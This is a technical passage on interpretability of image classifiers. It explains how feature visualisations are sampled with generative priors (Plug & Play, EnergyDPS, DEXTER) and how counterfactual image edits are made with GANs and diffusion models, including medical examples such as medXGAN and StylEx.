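An uphill search with a penalty maximises $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, which is the same as finding the peak of a distribution proportional to $e^{s(x) - \lambda R(x)}$. The penalty therefore acts as a prior proportional to $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$. MACO and VITAL also end at peaks. MACO, a search by Fel and colleagues, adjusts only the phases of waves, while VITAL, a 2025 method, aligns its pictures with real images.

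The most probable image under a distribution can look very different from a typical sample. Suppose each of an image's $d$ pixels is drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on mid-grey, with a standard deviation of one. The most probable image is flat grey, because every pixel is at its most likely value, but samples look like static. Their distance from flat grey is about $\sqrt{d}$, and a bound derived by Zhou and colleagues implies that with 100 pixels, fewer than one sample in a million comes within half that distance.

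However, an untypical image isn't always misleading. If we add a unit whose activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, $s(x) = w \cdot x$, the tilted distribution is the same static centred on $\beta w$. The peak, $\beta w$, shows the unit's weights clearly, whereas noise obscures them in each sample, so most people would prefer the peak here.

Samples are more useful when a unit responds to several things. Zhou and colleagues describe a tennis-related feature. In the pictures with lower activations, they saw green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often without a ball. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared consistently and the surroundings became more varied. A search for the maximum would have found only the ball. Sampling at a single high $\beta$ would have nearly the same problem, because the tilted distribution concentrates on the strongest images as $\beta$ grows. It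 is better to sample at several values of $\beta$.

### Plug and Play Generative Networks

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) applied this probabilistic view to DGN-AM, the latent search discussed above. DGN-AM's pictures had little variety, and different random starts often led to the same composition, such as a close-up of a single cardoon (a thistle-like plant) against a green background.

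They wanted to draw images from $p(x \mid y = c)$, the distribution of realistic images given that the classifier's label is $c$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x \mid y = c) \propto p(x)\,P_c(x),$$

where $P_c(x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$. This is the tilted distribution with $s = \log P_c$ and $\beta = 1$. The method draws from it by a random walk. Each update changes the image by

$$\Delta x = \epsilon_1\, g_{\text{prior}} + \epsilon_2\, g_{\text{class}} + \epsilon_3\, z,$$

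where $g_{\text{prior}}$ is the gradient of $\log p(x)$ with respect to the pixels, $g_{\text{class}}$ is the gradient of $\log P_c(x)$, and $z$ is a fresh set of random numbers from a standard normal distribution.

The first term, the prior term, makes the image look more like a generic image of any class. The class term moves it towards an image that the classifier assigns to class $c$ with more confidence. The noise term adds a small random change to every number, so the walk can visit different images instead of settling on one peak.

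If the multipliers have the right proportions, the walk visits images approximately in proportion to their probability. Making $\epsilon_2$ larger than $\epsilon_1$ has the same effect as setting $\beta$ to $\epsilon_2/\epsilon_1$. Among earlier methods, a pixel search without a prior corresponds to $(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \epsilon_3) = (0, 1, 0)$. DGN-AM, which makes the same kind of update to the code $h$, corresponds to $(\lambda, 1, 0)$, with a normal distribution centred on zero as its prior. Neither method adds noise, because $\epsilon_3 = 0$ in both.

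The prior term needs the gradient of $\log p(x)$, which nobody can write down for photographs. Nguyen and colleagues estimated it with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove a small amount of added noise. If $R(x)$ is the network's cleaned-up version of $x$ and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise used in training, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} \approx \frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2}.$$

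In other words, the correction that the network makes to an image points towards more probable images.

Building a good denoiser turned out to be difficult. One that worked directly on pixels was a poor model of the images, and the walk moved slowly. Nguyen and colleagues then returned to DGN-AM's generator and its codes of 4,096 numbers, and trained a seven-layer denoiser on the codes. The walk moved faster, but the pictures were about as good and as varied as DGN-AM's. The version that worked used two networks they already had. The generator $G$ turns a code into an image, and the encoder $E$, the lower part of AlexNet, turns the image back into a code. Together they form an autoencoder for codes, $R(h) = E(G(h))$, so the prior term becomes

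$$\epsilon_1\big(E(G(h)) - h\big).$$

If a code describes something the generator cannot draw properly, the encoder maps the resulting picture to a different code, and the prior term pulls the search towards that new code. Nguyen and colleagues tried training the generator with added noise, as the theory of denoising requires, but got the best pictures without it.

The best settings were $(10^{-5}, 1, 10^{-17})$. In a correct random walk of this type, the variance of the noise should be twice the step size, so $10^{-17}$ is far too small for either step. The procedure is therefore closer to an uphill search with a learned prior than to true sampling. The pictures were still much more varied than DGN-AM's. For the cardoon class, they resembled a random selection of real cardoon photographs. Nguyen and colleagues judged this mainly by looking at the pictures. In one check, they ran ten walks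 of 200 steps, discarded images with a class probability below 0.97 and laid out 400 of the rest in a grid.

Variety matters most for hidden units. Earlier researchers had identified unit 196 in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer as a face detector. The new pictures for this unit included many types of human and dog faces, but also house windows and something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. A single picture of a face would have supported the label without showing that the unit also responds to other things.

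Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with an image-captioning network, which revealed the limits of what the generator could produce. The method could distinguish a red car from a blue one, but it often failed for people and giraffes, which are not categories in the generator's training set. It also produced some unrecognisable images that scored highly for their captions, so the learned prior had not eliminated fooling images. As in DGN-AM, the prior is not independent of the default classifier, because both terms use AlexNet.

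### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model solves the denoiser's problem. It is trained to remove different amounts of noise from real images, from almost none to almost pure static. By the same relation as above, its corrections give the gradient of $\log p$ at every noise level. To generate an image, the model applies these corrections one after another, adding a little fresh noise at nearly every step.

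Zhou and colleagues use an unmodified diffusion model as the prior and add the unit's gradient during generation. They call the method EnergyDPS. Let $\bar\alpha_i$ be a number that falls from 1 for a clean image to nearly 0 for pure static. The procedure is:

1. Start with an image $x_N$ of pure static.
2. At step $i$, run the diffusion model on the noisy image $x_i$ to get $\hat u_i$, its estimate of the gradient of $\log p$ at that noise level.
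3. Use the estimate to predict what the finished image will look like: $\hat x_0 = \big(x_i + (1 - \bar\alpha_i)\,\hat u_i\big)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}$.
4. Take an ordinary denoising step from $x_i$ towards $\hat x_0$ and add fresh noise, giving $x'_{i-1}$.
5. Run the network under study on $\hat x_0$ and read the activation $s(\hat x_0)$. Compute by backpropagation how it would change with each pixel of $x_i$.
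6. Move the image along that gradient, $x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i} s(\hat x_0)$, where $\zeta_i$ is a step size, and return to step 2 until no noise is left.

The prior, activation and noise terms of the 2016 update are all here. (Related methods begin with a partly noised photograph instead of static, which gives counterfactual images.)

The network under study receives the prediction $\hat x_0$ instead of the noisy image $x_i$, which is sensible because a network trained on clean photographs may respond unpredictably to noise. But this makes the sampling approximate. An exact sampler would average $e^{\beta s}$ over all the finished images that $x_i$ could still become. EnergyDPS uses the activation for a single predicted image, which early on is a blurred average of the possibilities. In the stripes example with $\beta = 4$, the few possible outcomes with bold stripes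 would dominate the exact average, but the blurred prediction might have hardly any stripes, so its activation would give little guidance.

Zhou and colleagues prove that guidance with the exact correction would sample from the tilted distribution, and acknowledge that their shortcut is inexact. They could instead train an extra network to estimate the correction, but they would have to retrain it for every feature and every $\beta$, and there may be thousands of features.

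### The test on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on a convolutional version of DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabeled images. They studied features from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. They trained it on one intermediate layer's activations for a million ImageNet photographs. For 100 randomly chosen features with high activations, they compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a prompt. They tuned each method to reach about the same activation as the four photographs that activated the feature most. The average activations were 16.2 for EnergyDPS, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer.

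Matching the activations is good practice, because a method could otherwise produce prettier pictures by activating the feature less. On QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of picture quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. On NRQM, another automatic measure, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer practically tied at 6.78 and 6.75, while MACO scored 4.49.

Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, also rated the pictures without knowing which method had made them. For each feature and method, they saw four pictures in a grid, described what the pictures had in common and rated how clear this common element was from 1 to 4. All six gave EnergyDPS the highest average rating. The two AI models gave it 2.90 and 3.09, compared with 2.09 and 2.57 for MACO and 2.14 and 1.90 for DiffExplainer.

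All four people scored EnergyDPS highest, but by different margins. One gave it 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. The individual scores average 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. The paper's summary has slightly different figures of 2.92, 1.92 and 1.95, which still put EnergyDPS first but place DiffExplainer above MACO.

None of these ratings measures whether a description of the pictures is true of the feature. A rater can see that four pictures all contain wings, but not whether the feature responds to the wings or to something the generator always draws with them. The comparison with DiffExplainer also doesn't isolate the search method, because EnergyDPS used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet and DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion. Zhou and colleagues think this put EnergyDPS at a disadvantage, because Stable Diffusion is the stronger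 model. However, an ImageNet generator closely matches the features, which they extracted from ImageNet photographs.

They also ran EnergyDPS with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces. QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and they conclude that a narrow prior can distort the pictures, so readers should always interpret them relative to the prior. NRQM fell only from 6.78 to 6.74, so it is unlikely to detect subtler problems with a prior than training only on faces.

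Another of their experiments shows how little a given activation determines about a picture. They guided samples for one feature while also rewarding similarity to a text describing a great white shark. As the similarity score rose from 4 to 41, the content of the pictures changed greatly, although the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Zhou and colleagues take this as a warning against adding a second objective. But the second objective, $f$ with weight $\eta$, enters the formula as

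$$p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x) + \eta f(x)} = \big[p(x)\,e^{\eta f(x)}\big]\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

which is the original formula with a different prior. So two generators could give very different pictures of the same feature, and the activations would not reveal which was more informative.

In a smaller experiment on one feature, unguided samples had an average activation of about 0.001, and guidance raised it to 6, 10 and 16. Samples with higher activations were further from the unguided ones, as the theory predicts, but this does not show that they moved as little as possible. In another small experiment, GPT-5.4 rated EnergyDPS pictures of 100 transcoder features and 100 single neurons. The features averaged 2.90 and the neurons 2.24, and 74% of the features but only 28% of the neurons passed the cut-off of 2.5, perhaps because many neurons respond to a mixture of things. An EnergyDPS picture took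 96 seconds on a high-end processor, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer.

Zhou and colleagues also switched off the guidance at any step where the activation exceeded a preset cap, to avoid overshooting. This moves the procedure further from sampling the tilted distribution. As a limitation, they emphasise that a prior made of natural images favours natural-looking explanations. If a network relies on a pattern that doesn't look natural, EnergyDPS may miss it.

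### Searching for a prompt

DiffExplainer and DEXTER leave the process of image generation alone and search for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion produce activating images. If $p(x \mid c)$ is the distribution of images for prompt $c$, the search is for

$$c^* = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}[s(x)].$$

As mentioned earlier, DiffExplainer's prompts are lists of numbers (vectors), while DEXTER's are actual words.

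Words are hard to search over because an uphill search needs small changes, and there is no small change from "dog" to "snow". Carnemolla and colleagues therefore adjust a set of numbers placed in front of a sentence whose blanks the language model BERT fills in. A technique called the Gumbel-softmax selects one word for each blank but still lets a gradient through. Since BERT and Stable Diffusion have different vocabularies, a table translates between them. A word with no counterpart becomes a row of zeros, and the search learns to avoid it. The second training signal mentioned earlier uses a record of how well each word has done on average in each blank. It adjusts the same numbers so that BERT, whose own weights stay fixed, predicts the best word so far.

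The record of good words is essential. The main test used 30 ImageNet classes, half of them annotated for features that belong to the object and half for spurious features such as the background. For each class, Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images and counted how many activated the class. Prompts of several words produced an average of 75.4 activating images with the record and 11.8 without it. Single-word prompts averaged 43.9 with the record and 23.7 without it.

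They compared DEXTER's prompts with simpler ones. For the classes annotated for object features, a prompt containing just the class name scored 86.4 and DEXTER 87.9, so the search gained almost nothing. For the spurious-feature classes, the class name scored 43.1 and DEXTER 63.0, though scores varied widely between classes, with standard deviations of about 39 and 31 respectively. The gain makes sense if the classifier relies on something that its label does not mention. For example, Carnemolla and colleagues examined the five most active features for "dog sled" in a version of ResNet-50. The dataset's annotators had marked all five as spurious, and none included a sled. DiffExplainer averaged 39.8 across both groups, but this test used captions of its images as prompts, which may have lost most of what its original prompts expressed.

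A second experiment tested whether DEXTER's words identify the photographs that a classifier gets wrong. Carnemolla and colleagues used two classifiers. The first recognizes blond hair and was trained on photographs of celebrities in which few of the blond people were men. The second distinguishes water birds from land birds and was trained on photographs in which the background usually matched the type of bird. They searched for words that activate each class and used CLIP, an image-and-text model, to find photographs that match those words. They then retrained each classifier with extra attention to the groups on which it did worst. Accuracy on the worst group of celebrities was 91.3%, compared with 47.7% for ordinary training and 90.4% for the best competing method. Accuracy on the worst group of birds was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training and 92.4% for the best competing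 method.

This is better evidence of faithfulness than a rating of picture quality, because the words helped correct an error on real photographs. But the evidence is indirect, because CLIP and the retraining method also contributed to the correction. Carnemolla and colleagues describe DEXTER as needing no data, which is true of the search for words but not of the later steps.

They also used DEXTER to write reports on bias. They trained two classifiers to predict age group from faces, one on a balanced dataset and the other on a dataset with too many men in one age group and too many women in the other. For each age group, DEXTER generated 50 images, a language model captioned them, and a second instance of the model summarised the captions. People who had been told about the biases in the datasets rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average. Knowing the biases helped them judge accuracy,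 but it may also have made them more generous. The reports had an average similarity of 0.90 to reports written in the same way from the training photographs.

Carnemolla and colleagues checked whether the language model invented its explanations. When they added the most prominent visual cue from each report to the image prompt, the classifier's activation rose. They also started some searches with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and these searches still found features of the right class. These checks make it less likely that the starting words or the language model produced the findings, but Stable Diffusion could still have influenced them because it generated every image.

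### What a prompt cannot express

Zhou and colleagues object that a prompt cannot express every visual feature. Their argument follows from the identity used earlier to justify the tilted distribution. Let $q_\beta$ be the tilted distribution with average activation $m$, and let $q$ be any distribution that a prompt can produce with an average of at least $m$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta).$$

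If no prompt gives exactly the tilted distribution, even the best prompt changes the mix of images more than necessary. The inequality does not give the size of the difference. It may be negligible for a class such as "tiger", since there is a word for it, but large for a hidden feature that responds to a particular curve or mesh.

The evidence on the size of the difference is limited. Zhou and colleagues ran DEXTER on only one DINOv3 feature, which seems to respond to wing-like shapes, and they were testing a competitor's method on a task for which its developers had not reported results. The highest activation they obtained was 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer reached 16.5 on the same feature, so the failure does not extend to prompts made of vectors. However, on many of the features, DiffExplainer's pictures differed in content from what the top photographs,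 MACO and EnergyDPS all showed. That fits the inequality, which allows a prompt to reach the required activation through unnecessary changes. It also fits the earlier finding that people preferred DiffExplainer to DEXTER for matching shape, texture and colour, since vectors can specify visual detail that words cannot describe.

### Features inside the diffusion model

Researchers can also study the units of a diffusion model itself. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* studies a layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using an uphill search instead of sampling. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. The method searches over this compressed version. A feature can have different roles early and late in generation, so the method first finds up to three stages at which the feature is most often among the strongest, and makes a separate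 picture for each. It can also add the amount of noise the model expects at that stage, though it was unclear whether this helped.

Even in the compressed version, every search in the tuning experiments turned into fine-grained noise unless it began with a suitable image. To make one, the method amplifies the feature under study while Stable Diffusion generates a picture. This could bias the result, because the feature has already influenced the image the search starts from. At one stage, the pictures for a feature that responds to human figures looked much like the plain starting image. For the feature that responds to diagonal compositions, the starting images were mostly uniform grey-beige strokes and less informative than the final pictures, so the search had clearly added information.

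The method produced clearer pictures for features from a sparse autoencoder than for the layer's original channels. One channel's pictures mixed eyes, paws, feathers and fur, even though the search had raised its activation to 14.3, well above the usual 3 to 5. The diagonal feature's pictures remained readable at an activation of 10.6, compared with a usual maximum of 3 to 4. The comparison is based on visual inspection, without ratings by independent viewers.

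## Editing a given image until the classifier's answer changes

The searches described so far start from noise, a random code or a list of words, and end with an image that a unit responds to strongly. Such an image describes the classifier in general, whereas a counterfactual image explains its output for one particular image. If a classifier gives a patient's X-ray a 90% probability of an enlarged heart, for example, an algorithm edits that X-ray until the score changes. The edited X-ray shows a radiologist why the classifier gave the original score and what would have to be different for it to classify the X-ray as normal.

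Starting from a real image lets the viewer compare the edited version with the original. Both should show the same ribs, posture and pacemaker, so only the remaining differences can explain the change in score. Edited images also reveal a different part of the classifier's behaviour from images made to get the highest possible score. The highest-scoring image may show a heart larger than any patient's, but an edit only has to move the image across the decision boundary, where other features may matter more.

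Many images that change the answer are useless as explanations. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) points out that replacing a cat with an arbitrary dog changes a classifier's answer but also changes everything else. An adversarial example has the opposite problem, because the pixel changes are too small to see. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples by requiring that people can perceive and understand the change. This requirement concerns the viewer, since an adversarial example is also accurate evidence about the classifier, as the fooling images were. Researchers exclude adversarial examples because they want to know about differences that occur between real images.

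### Inversion, movement and comparison

With a generator $G$ and a classifier $f$, the general recipe for editing an image $x_0$ is:

1. Find a code $h_0$ for which $G(h_0)$ looks like $x_0$. This is called inversion. One can search for the code by gradient descent on the difference between the two images, or train an encoder, a network that predicts the code directly from the image.
2. Move the code away from $h_0$ until the classifier gives the edited image the desired score.
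3. Penalise the distance from the starting image during the move, so that nothing changes without need.
4. Compare $G(h^*)$, the edited image, with $G(h_0)$. A comparison with $x_0$ itself would count every inversion error as an edit.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to minimising

$$\ell\big(f(G(h)),\, c\big) + \lambda_d\, d\big(G(h),\, G(h_0)\big) + \lambda_r R(h).$$

The first term measures how far the classifier's output is from the desired output $c$. The second term is the distance between the edited and unedited images. Without it, the search could return any image of the other class. The third term penalises unusual codes, as in DGN-AM, though some methods omit it and rely on the generator alone. The weights $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_r$ must be chosen by hand. If $\lambda_d$ is too large, the search stops before the classifier's answer changes, and if it is too small, the edit contains unnecessary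 changes.

The choice of distance also affects which features appear in the explanation. Suppose a code has two numbers, one for heart size and one for lung brightness, and we measure the distance $d$ between codes. The log-odds of disease rise by 2 for each unit of heart size and by 1 for each unit of lung brightness, and raising them by 4 changes the classifier's answer. If $d$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, the shortest move is $(1.6, 0.8)$, which has a length of 1.79. If $d$ is the sum of the absolute changes, known as the $\ell_1$ distance, the shortest move is $(2, 0)$, which has a sum of 2, compared with 2.4 for the first move. Someone who saw only the second edit, which changes just the heart, would not learn that lung brightness also affects the score.

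### How researchers measure an edit

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, sort the usual measurements into validity, closeness, realism and diversity.

Validity, also called the flip rate, is the share of edited images that the classifier assigns to the desired class. Closeness is the average distance between the original and the edited image, measured either in pixels or by LPIPS. LPIPS compares the activations that the two images cause in a separate pretrained network, and it matches human perception better than pixel distance does. Diversity is how much several edits of the same image differ from one another, and few papers report it.

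For realism, the standard score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes two sets of images through a pretrained network and compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of their activations:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_1 - \mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Lower values are better. The two sets are often the original images and their edited versions, as in Väth and colleagues and in *DocVCE* (2025), which explains classifiers of scanned documents. With these sets, an algorithm that returned every image unchanged would get a perfect score of zero.

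Of these measurements, the flip rate bears most directly on faithfulness because it alone depends on the classifier under study. A high flip rate is only a minimum requirement, since adversarial examples can also reach 100%. Closeness to the original image helps indirectly, because a smaller edit leaves fewer possible reasons for the change in score. Realism, as explained earlier, is not evidence of faithfulness. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) finds that earlier evaluations focused on small changes and image quality.

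To separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples, Väth and colleagues run the edited images through a group of other classifiers, which they call an oracle, and count how often it agrees with the classifier under study. This works well if the classifier relies on the right features. But if it relies on a scanner mark instead of signs of disease, a faithful edit would change only the mark. An oracle that doesn't use the mark would disagree with the classifier, so the faithful edit would score badly. If the oracle had learned to use the mark from the same training images, it would agree, and the edit would be mistaken for a real change in the disease.

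### Shifting the code in a straight line

*Using StyleGAN for Visual Interpretability of Deep Learning Models on Medical Images* (Schutte, Moindrot and colleagues, 2021) replaces the separate search for each image with a single direction used for all images. It uses StyleGAN2, a GAN that first converts random noise into an intermediate code $w$ of 512 numbers. Visual properties tend to vary along straight lines in the space of these codes.

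They trained the generator on medical images, then sampled codes and generated a picture from each. These pairs served to train an encoder $E$ that recovers the code from the picture. They also ran the classifier on the generated pictures and fitted a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's answer from the code:

$$\tilde f(w) = \sigma(\alpha^\top w + \beta)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability, and $\alpha$ holds one weight for each number in the code. To explain the classifier's answer for a real image $x$, they computed $w = E(x)$ and generated $G(w + \lambda\alpha)$ for a range of $\lambda$. As in the example with the heart and lungs, moving along the weight vector changes a linear model's log-odds by a given amount over the shortest straight-line distance.

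The logistic regression only approximates the classifier. Shifting the code $w$ by $\lambda\alpha$ raises the regression's log-odds by exactly $\lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert^2$, whatever image the generator produces, but the real classifier's score may level off or fall. This can happen, for example, because the score depends nonlinearly on the code or because the shifted code lies outside the region the regression was trained on. Each edited image therefore has to be scored with the real classifier, by computing $f(G(w + \lambda\alpha))$.

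Schutte and colleagues report the AUC of both models, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On X-rays of knees with osteoarthritis, the classifier had an AUC of 89% and the imitation 80%. On microscope images of lymph nodes, where the task was to detect tumour cells, the classifier had an AUC of 92% and the imitation 95%. Schutte and colleagues do not specify whether they scored the imitation against the true labels or against the classifier's answers. Either way, two models can have the same AUC and use different features, so the share of images on which they agree would be more informative.

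The edited knee X-rays gradually showed a narrower joint space and bony spurs, both signs of osteoarthritis. In one case the series resembled the patient's own X-rays taken 12, 24 and 72 months later. Three radiologists who tried to tell real knee X-rays from generated ones were right only 58% of the time. As the tumour score rose in the lymph node images, tumour cells appeared and lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, disappeared. The encoder and generator reproduced the lymph node images imperfectly, perhaps because tissue varies more than knees and the generator underrepresents rare patterns.

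Schutte and colleagues conclude that both classifiers learned clinically relevant features. This is plausible, but a generator trained on arthritic knees would draw realistic arthritis along any direction that correlates with severity. If narrow joints and bone spurs usually occur together in the generator's pictures, the regression also can't show which of them the classifier uses.

### Separate codes for anatomy and disease

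*medXGAN* (Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues, 2022) reserves part of the generator's code for the classifier's decision from the start, so there is no need to look for a direction afterwards. The generator takes two codes, $z_1$ for anatomy and $z_2$ for disease. During training, $z_2$ is zero whenever the generator has to produce a healthy image and random otherwise, so each anatomy has one healthy version and many diseased ones. Training also adds a penalty of $-\log p_c(y \mid G)$ to the generator's usual GAN losses, where $p_c(y \mid G)$ is the fixed classifier's probability for the requested class $y$.

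To explain a real positive image $x$, they invert it by minimising

$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(G(z_1, z_2),\, x\big) + \mathrm{BCE}\big(C(G(z_1, z_2)),\, C(x)\big).$$

The first term is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the copy and the original. The second is the binary cross-entropy between the classifier's outputs $C$ for the two images. The second term is needed because a copy can look right but get a different score, and so would not help explain the original decision. Setting $z_2$ to zero turns the copy into its healthy version.

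They tested this on two classifiers, one for brain tumours in MRI scans and one for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Inversion reached similar codes from different random starts, with average cosine similarities of 0.965 for the MRI scans and 0.994 for the X-rays (1 means identical directions). It failed on unusual images such as heavily zoomed-in scans.

The classifiers assigned the requested class to 99.2% of the generated MRI scans and 93.7% of the generated X-rays, while their accuracy on real images was 85.2% and 75.0% respectively. Dravid and colleagues take the high figures as a sign that the generator has captured what the classifiers learned. The gap also means that generated cases are clearer than real ones, so an edit may exaggerate the features behind a real decision.

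The medXGAN paper compares its method with Grad-CAM, a saliency method that makes a coarse heatmap from the activations and gradients of a late layer. It takes the pixels that differ most between the diseased and healthy versions, replaces them with the image's average brightness, and measures how far the disease probability falls. It does the same with the pixels that Grad-CAM marks. For the MRI scans, the average drop was 0.97 with medXGAN and 0.89 with Grad-CAM. For the X-rays, it was 0.91 and 0.83. A strength of this test is that it uses the real classifier. However, the paper doesn't report how many pixels each method replaced, and replacing more of an image tends to lower the probability further.

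Dravid and colleagues also combined medXGAN with integrated gradients. The ordinary version of integrated gradients fades from a baseline image $x'$, usually a black one, to the real image $x$. It averages the classifier's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by each pixel's total change:

$$\mathrm{IG} = (x - x')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x}\, dt$$

The intermediate images are dimmed scans unlike anything in the training data. The new version uses the healthy image as the baseline and moves through the latent space, so that the intermediate images show a growing tumour:

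$$\mathrm{LIG} = \big[G(z_1, z_2) - G(z_1, 0)\big]\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(G(z_1, t z_2)\big)}{\partial x}\, dt$$

On the MRI scans, the method marked about a fifth as many pixels with the healthy version as the baseline as it did with the ordinary black image (a ratio of 0.21), and the marks looked less like noise. Much of this reduction follows from the choice of baseline. The formula multiplies every gradient by the difference between the scan and the baseline. A black image differs from a brain scan nearly everywhere, while the healthy version differs mainly around the tumour.

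Changing the path also removes a useful check on the new map. In ordinary integrated gradients, the values for all pixels add up to the difference in the classifier's output between the baseline and the real image, because every pixel changes at a constant rate from one to the other. On a path through latent space, a pixel may change quickly at first and slowly later, and the formula does not account for this. The sum therefore no longer has to match the change in output.

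### One style coordinate at a time

Schutte and colleagues' weight vector and medXGAN's disease code both change every relevant feature at once. StylEx, the method Lang and colleagues present in *Explaining in Style*, separates the features by using StyleGAN2's style coordinates, the numbers that control individual layers of the generator. Changing one coordinate often changes only one visual property, such as whether a cat's mouth is open.

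An ordinary StyleGAN2 is not trained to represent the details a classifier depends on, so "Explaining in Style" uses the classifier's output when training the generator. An encoder turns a real image $x$ into a code, and the generator reconstructs the image from the code and the classifier's output $C(x)$. The training loss combines the GAN loss and a smoothness term with two other losses. One penalises differences between the image and its reconstruction $x'$. The other is the KL divergence between $C(x')$ and $C(x)$, which is large if the classifier scores the two images differently. This last loss encourages the generator to reproduce whatever affects the score, although it could also reward patterns too faint to see.

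A procedure called AttFind then ranks the coordinates for a class $y$:

1. Take a set of images that the classifier does not assign to $y$. For each image, raise and lower every style coordinate in turn, run the classifier on the result and record the change in the score for $y$.
2. Average the changes over the images and select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase. Ignore any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions.
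3. Remove the images whose score this one change raised by more than a set threshold.
4. Repeat with the remaining images until enough coordinates have been selected or no images are left.

Because of step 3, each new coordinate covers images that the earlier ones did not. AttFind measures every effect on the real classifier, so it does not need an imitation of the classifier. For an individual image, one can list the coordinates with the largest effects, or add changes to them one by one until the classifier's answer changes.

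Lang and colleagues altered up to ten coordinates for each of 1,000 images and counted how many images changed class. They compared a generator trained with the classifier to one trained without it.

| Classifier | Ordinary training | Classifier in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
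| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

Including the classifier made almost no difference for faces, but it was essential for retinal images because the ordinary generator produced only healthy eyes. A generator that cannot draw lesions cannot show that the classifier responds to them. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that editing ten coordinates was seldom enough to change the classifier's answer, but editing 40 changed it for 94% of the images.

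They also tested whether people could recognise the selected properties. Participants saw two animations of one coordinate, then chose which of two further animations showed the same coordinate. For cats and dogs, they were right 93% of the time, compared with 65% for coordinates chosen by an earlier method. For perceived gender, the figures were 96% and 78%. In a second test, every participant used the word "glasses" to describe the top coordinate of the age classifier. These results show that the coordinates have a clear visual meaning, while the flip rates are the evidence that the classifier responds to them. *CheXplaining in Style* (Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to chest X-rays and added a faster way to find the coordinates.

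### Asking the generator for a score

*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) trains a generator to make the whole edit in one pass. The generator takes a code for the image and the probability that the classifier should assign to the result. Raising the requested probability in steps produces a series of pictures, such as the same face with a growing smile.

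They divided the range of probabilities into equal bins and trained the generator with three losses. A GAN loss makes the pictures realistic. A second loss compares the classifier's output for the edited picture with the requested probability. The third penalizes the generator if it fails to return the original image when asked for the original probability or when reversing an edit. Training it to reverse edits discourages the generator from discarding details it would need to restore the original. *DISSECT* (2021) notes that the method finds only one way to change the answer, because the generator learns one path per image. A classifier that responds to two features independently might therefore appear to use only one.

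The method preserved identity better in faces than in X-rays. Singla and colleagues used the encoder's codes to check whether an edited image was closer to its own original than to the edits of other images. This was true for 88.0% of the smile edits but only 27.9% of the edits for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The X-ray edits kept the size and shape of the lungs but did not preserve details such as the collar bones well.

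They then tested whether the pictures would reveal a deliberately introduced bias. They trained one smile classifier on photographs in which all the smiling people were men, and another on balanced photographs. A separate classifier judged the gender of the edited faces. When the edit removed a smile, the perceived gender changed in 35% of the pictures for the biased classifier and 8% for the balanced one. When it added a smile, the figures were 12% and 7%. The pictures therefore showed signs of the bias, mostly when the edit removed a smile. However, Singla and colleagues note that a GAN trained on biased data reproduces the bias, so the generator may have caused some of the changes.

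Most viewers missed the gender change. Online workers looked at edits made for the biased classifier and answered whether only the smile was changing or both the smile and the gender. The majority chose "smile and gender" for only 12.5% of the images. The gender change was much easier to see next to edits made for the unbiased classifier, but in practice nobody would have an unbiased classifier for comparison.

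*Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (Singla, Eslami and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version, with generators trained for three findings in chest X-rays. It compares the results with those of xGEM, which uses an older and blurrier type of generator, and CycleGAN, which translates normal X-rays into abnormal ones and back without using the classifier. An edit counted as a flip only if the classifier's probability changed by more than 0.8. The FID values below are for edits towards disease and are given as multiples of CycleGAN's.

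| Finding | Measure | Progressive exaggeration | xGEM | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Flip rate | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| | Relative FID | 4.3 | 12.5 | 1 |
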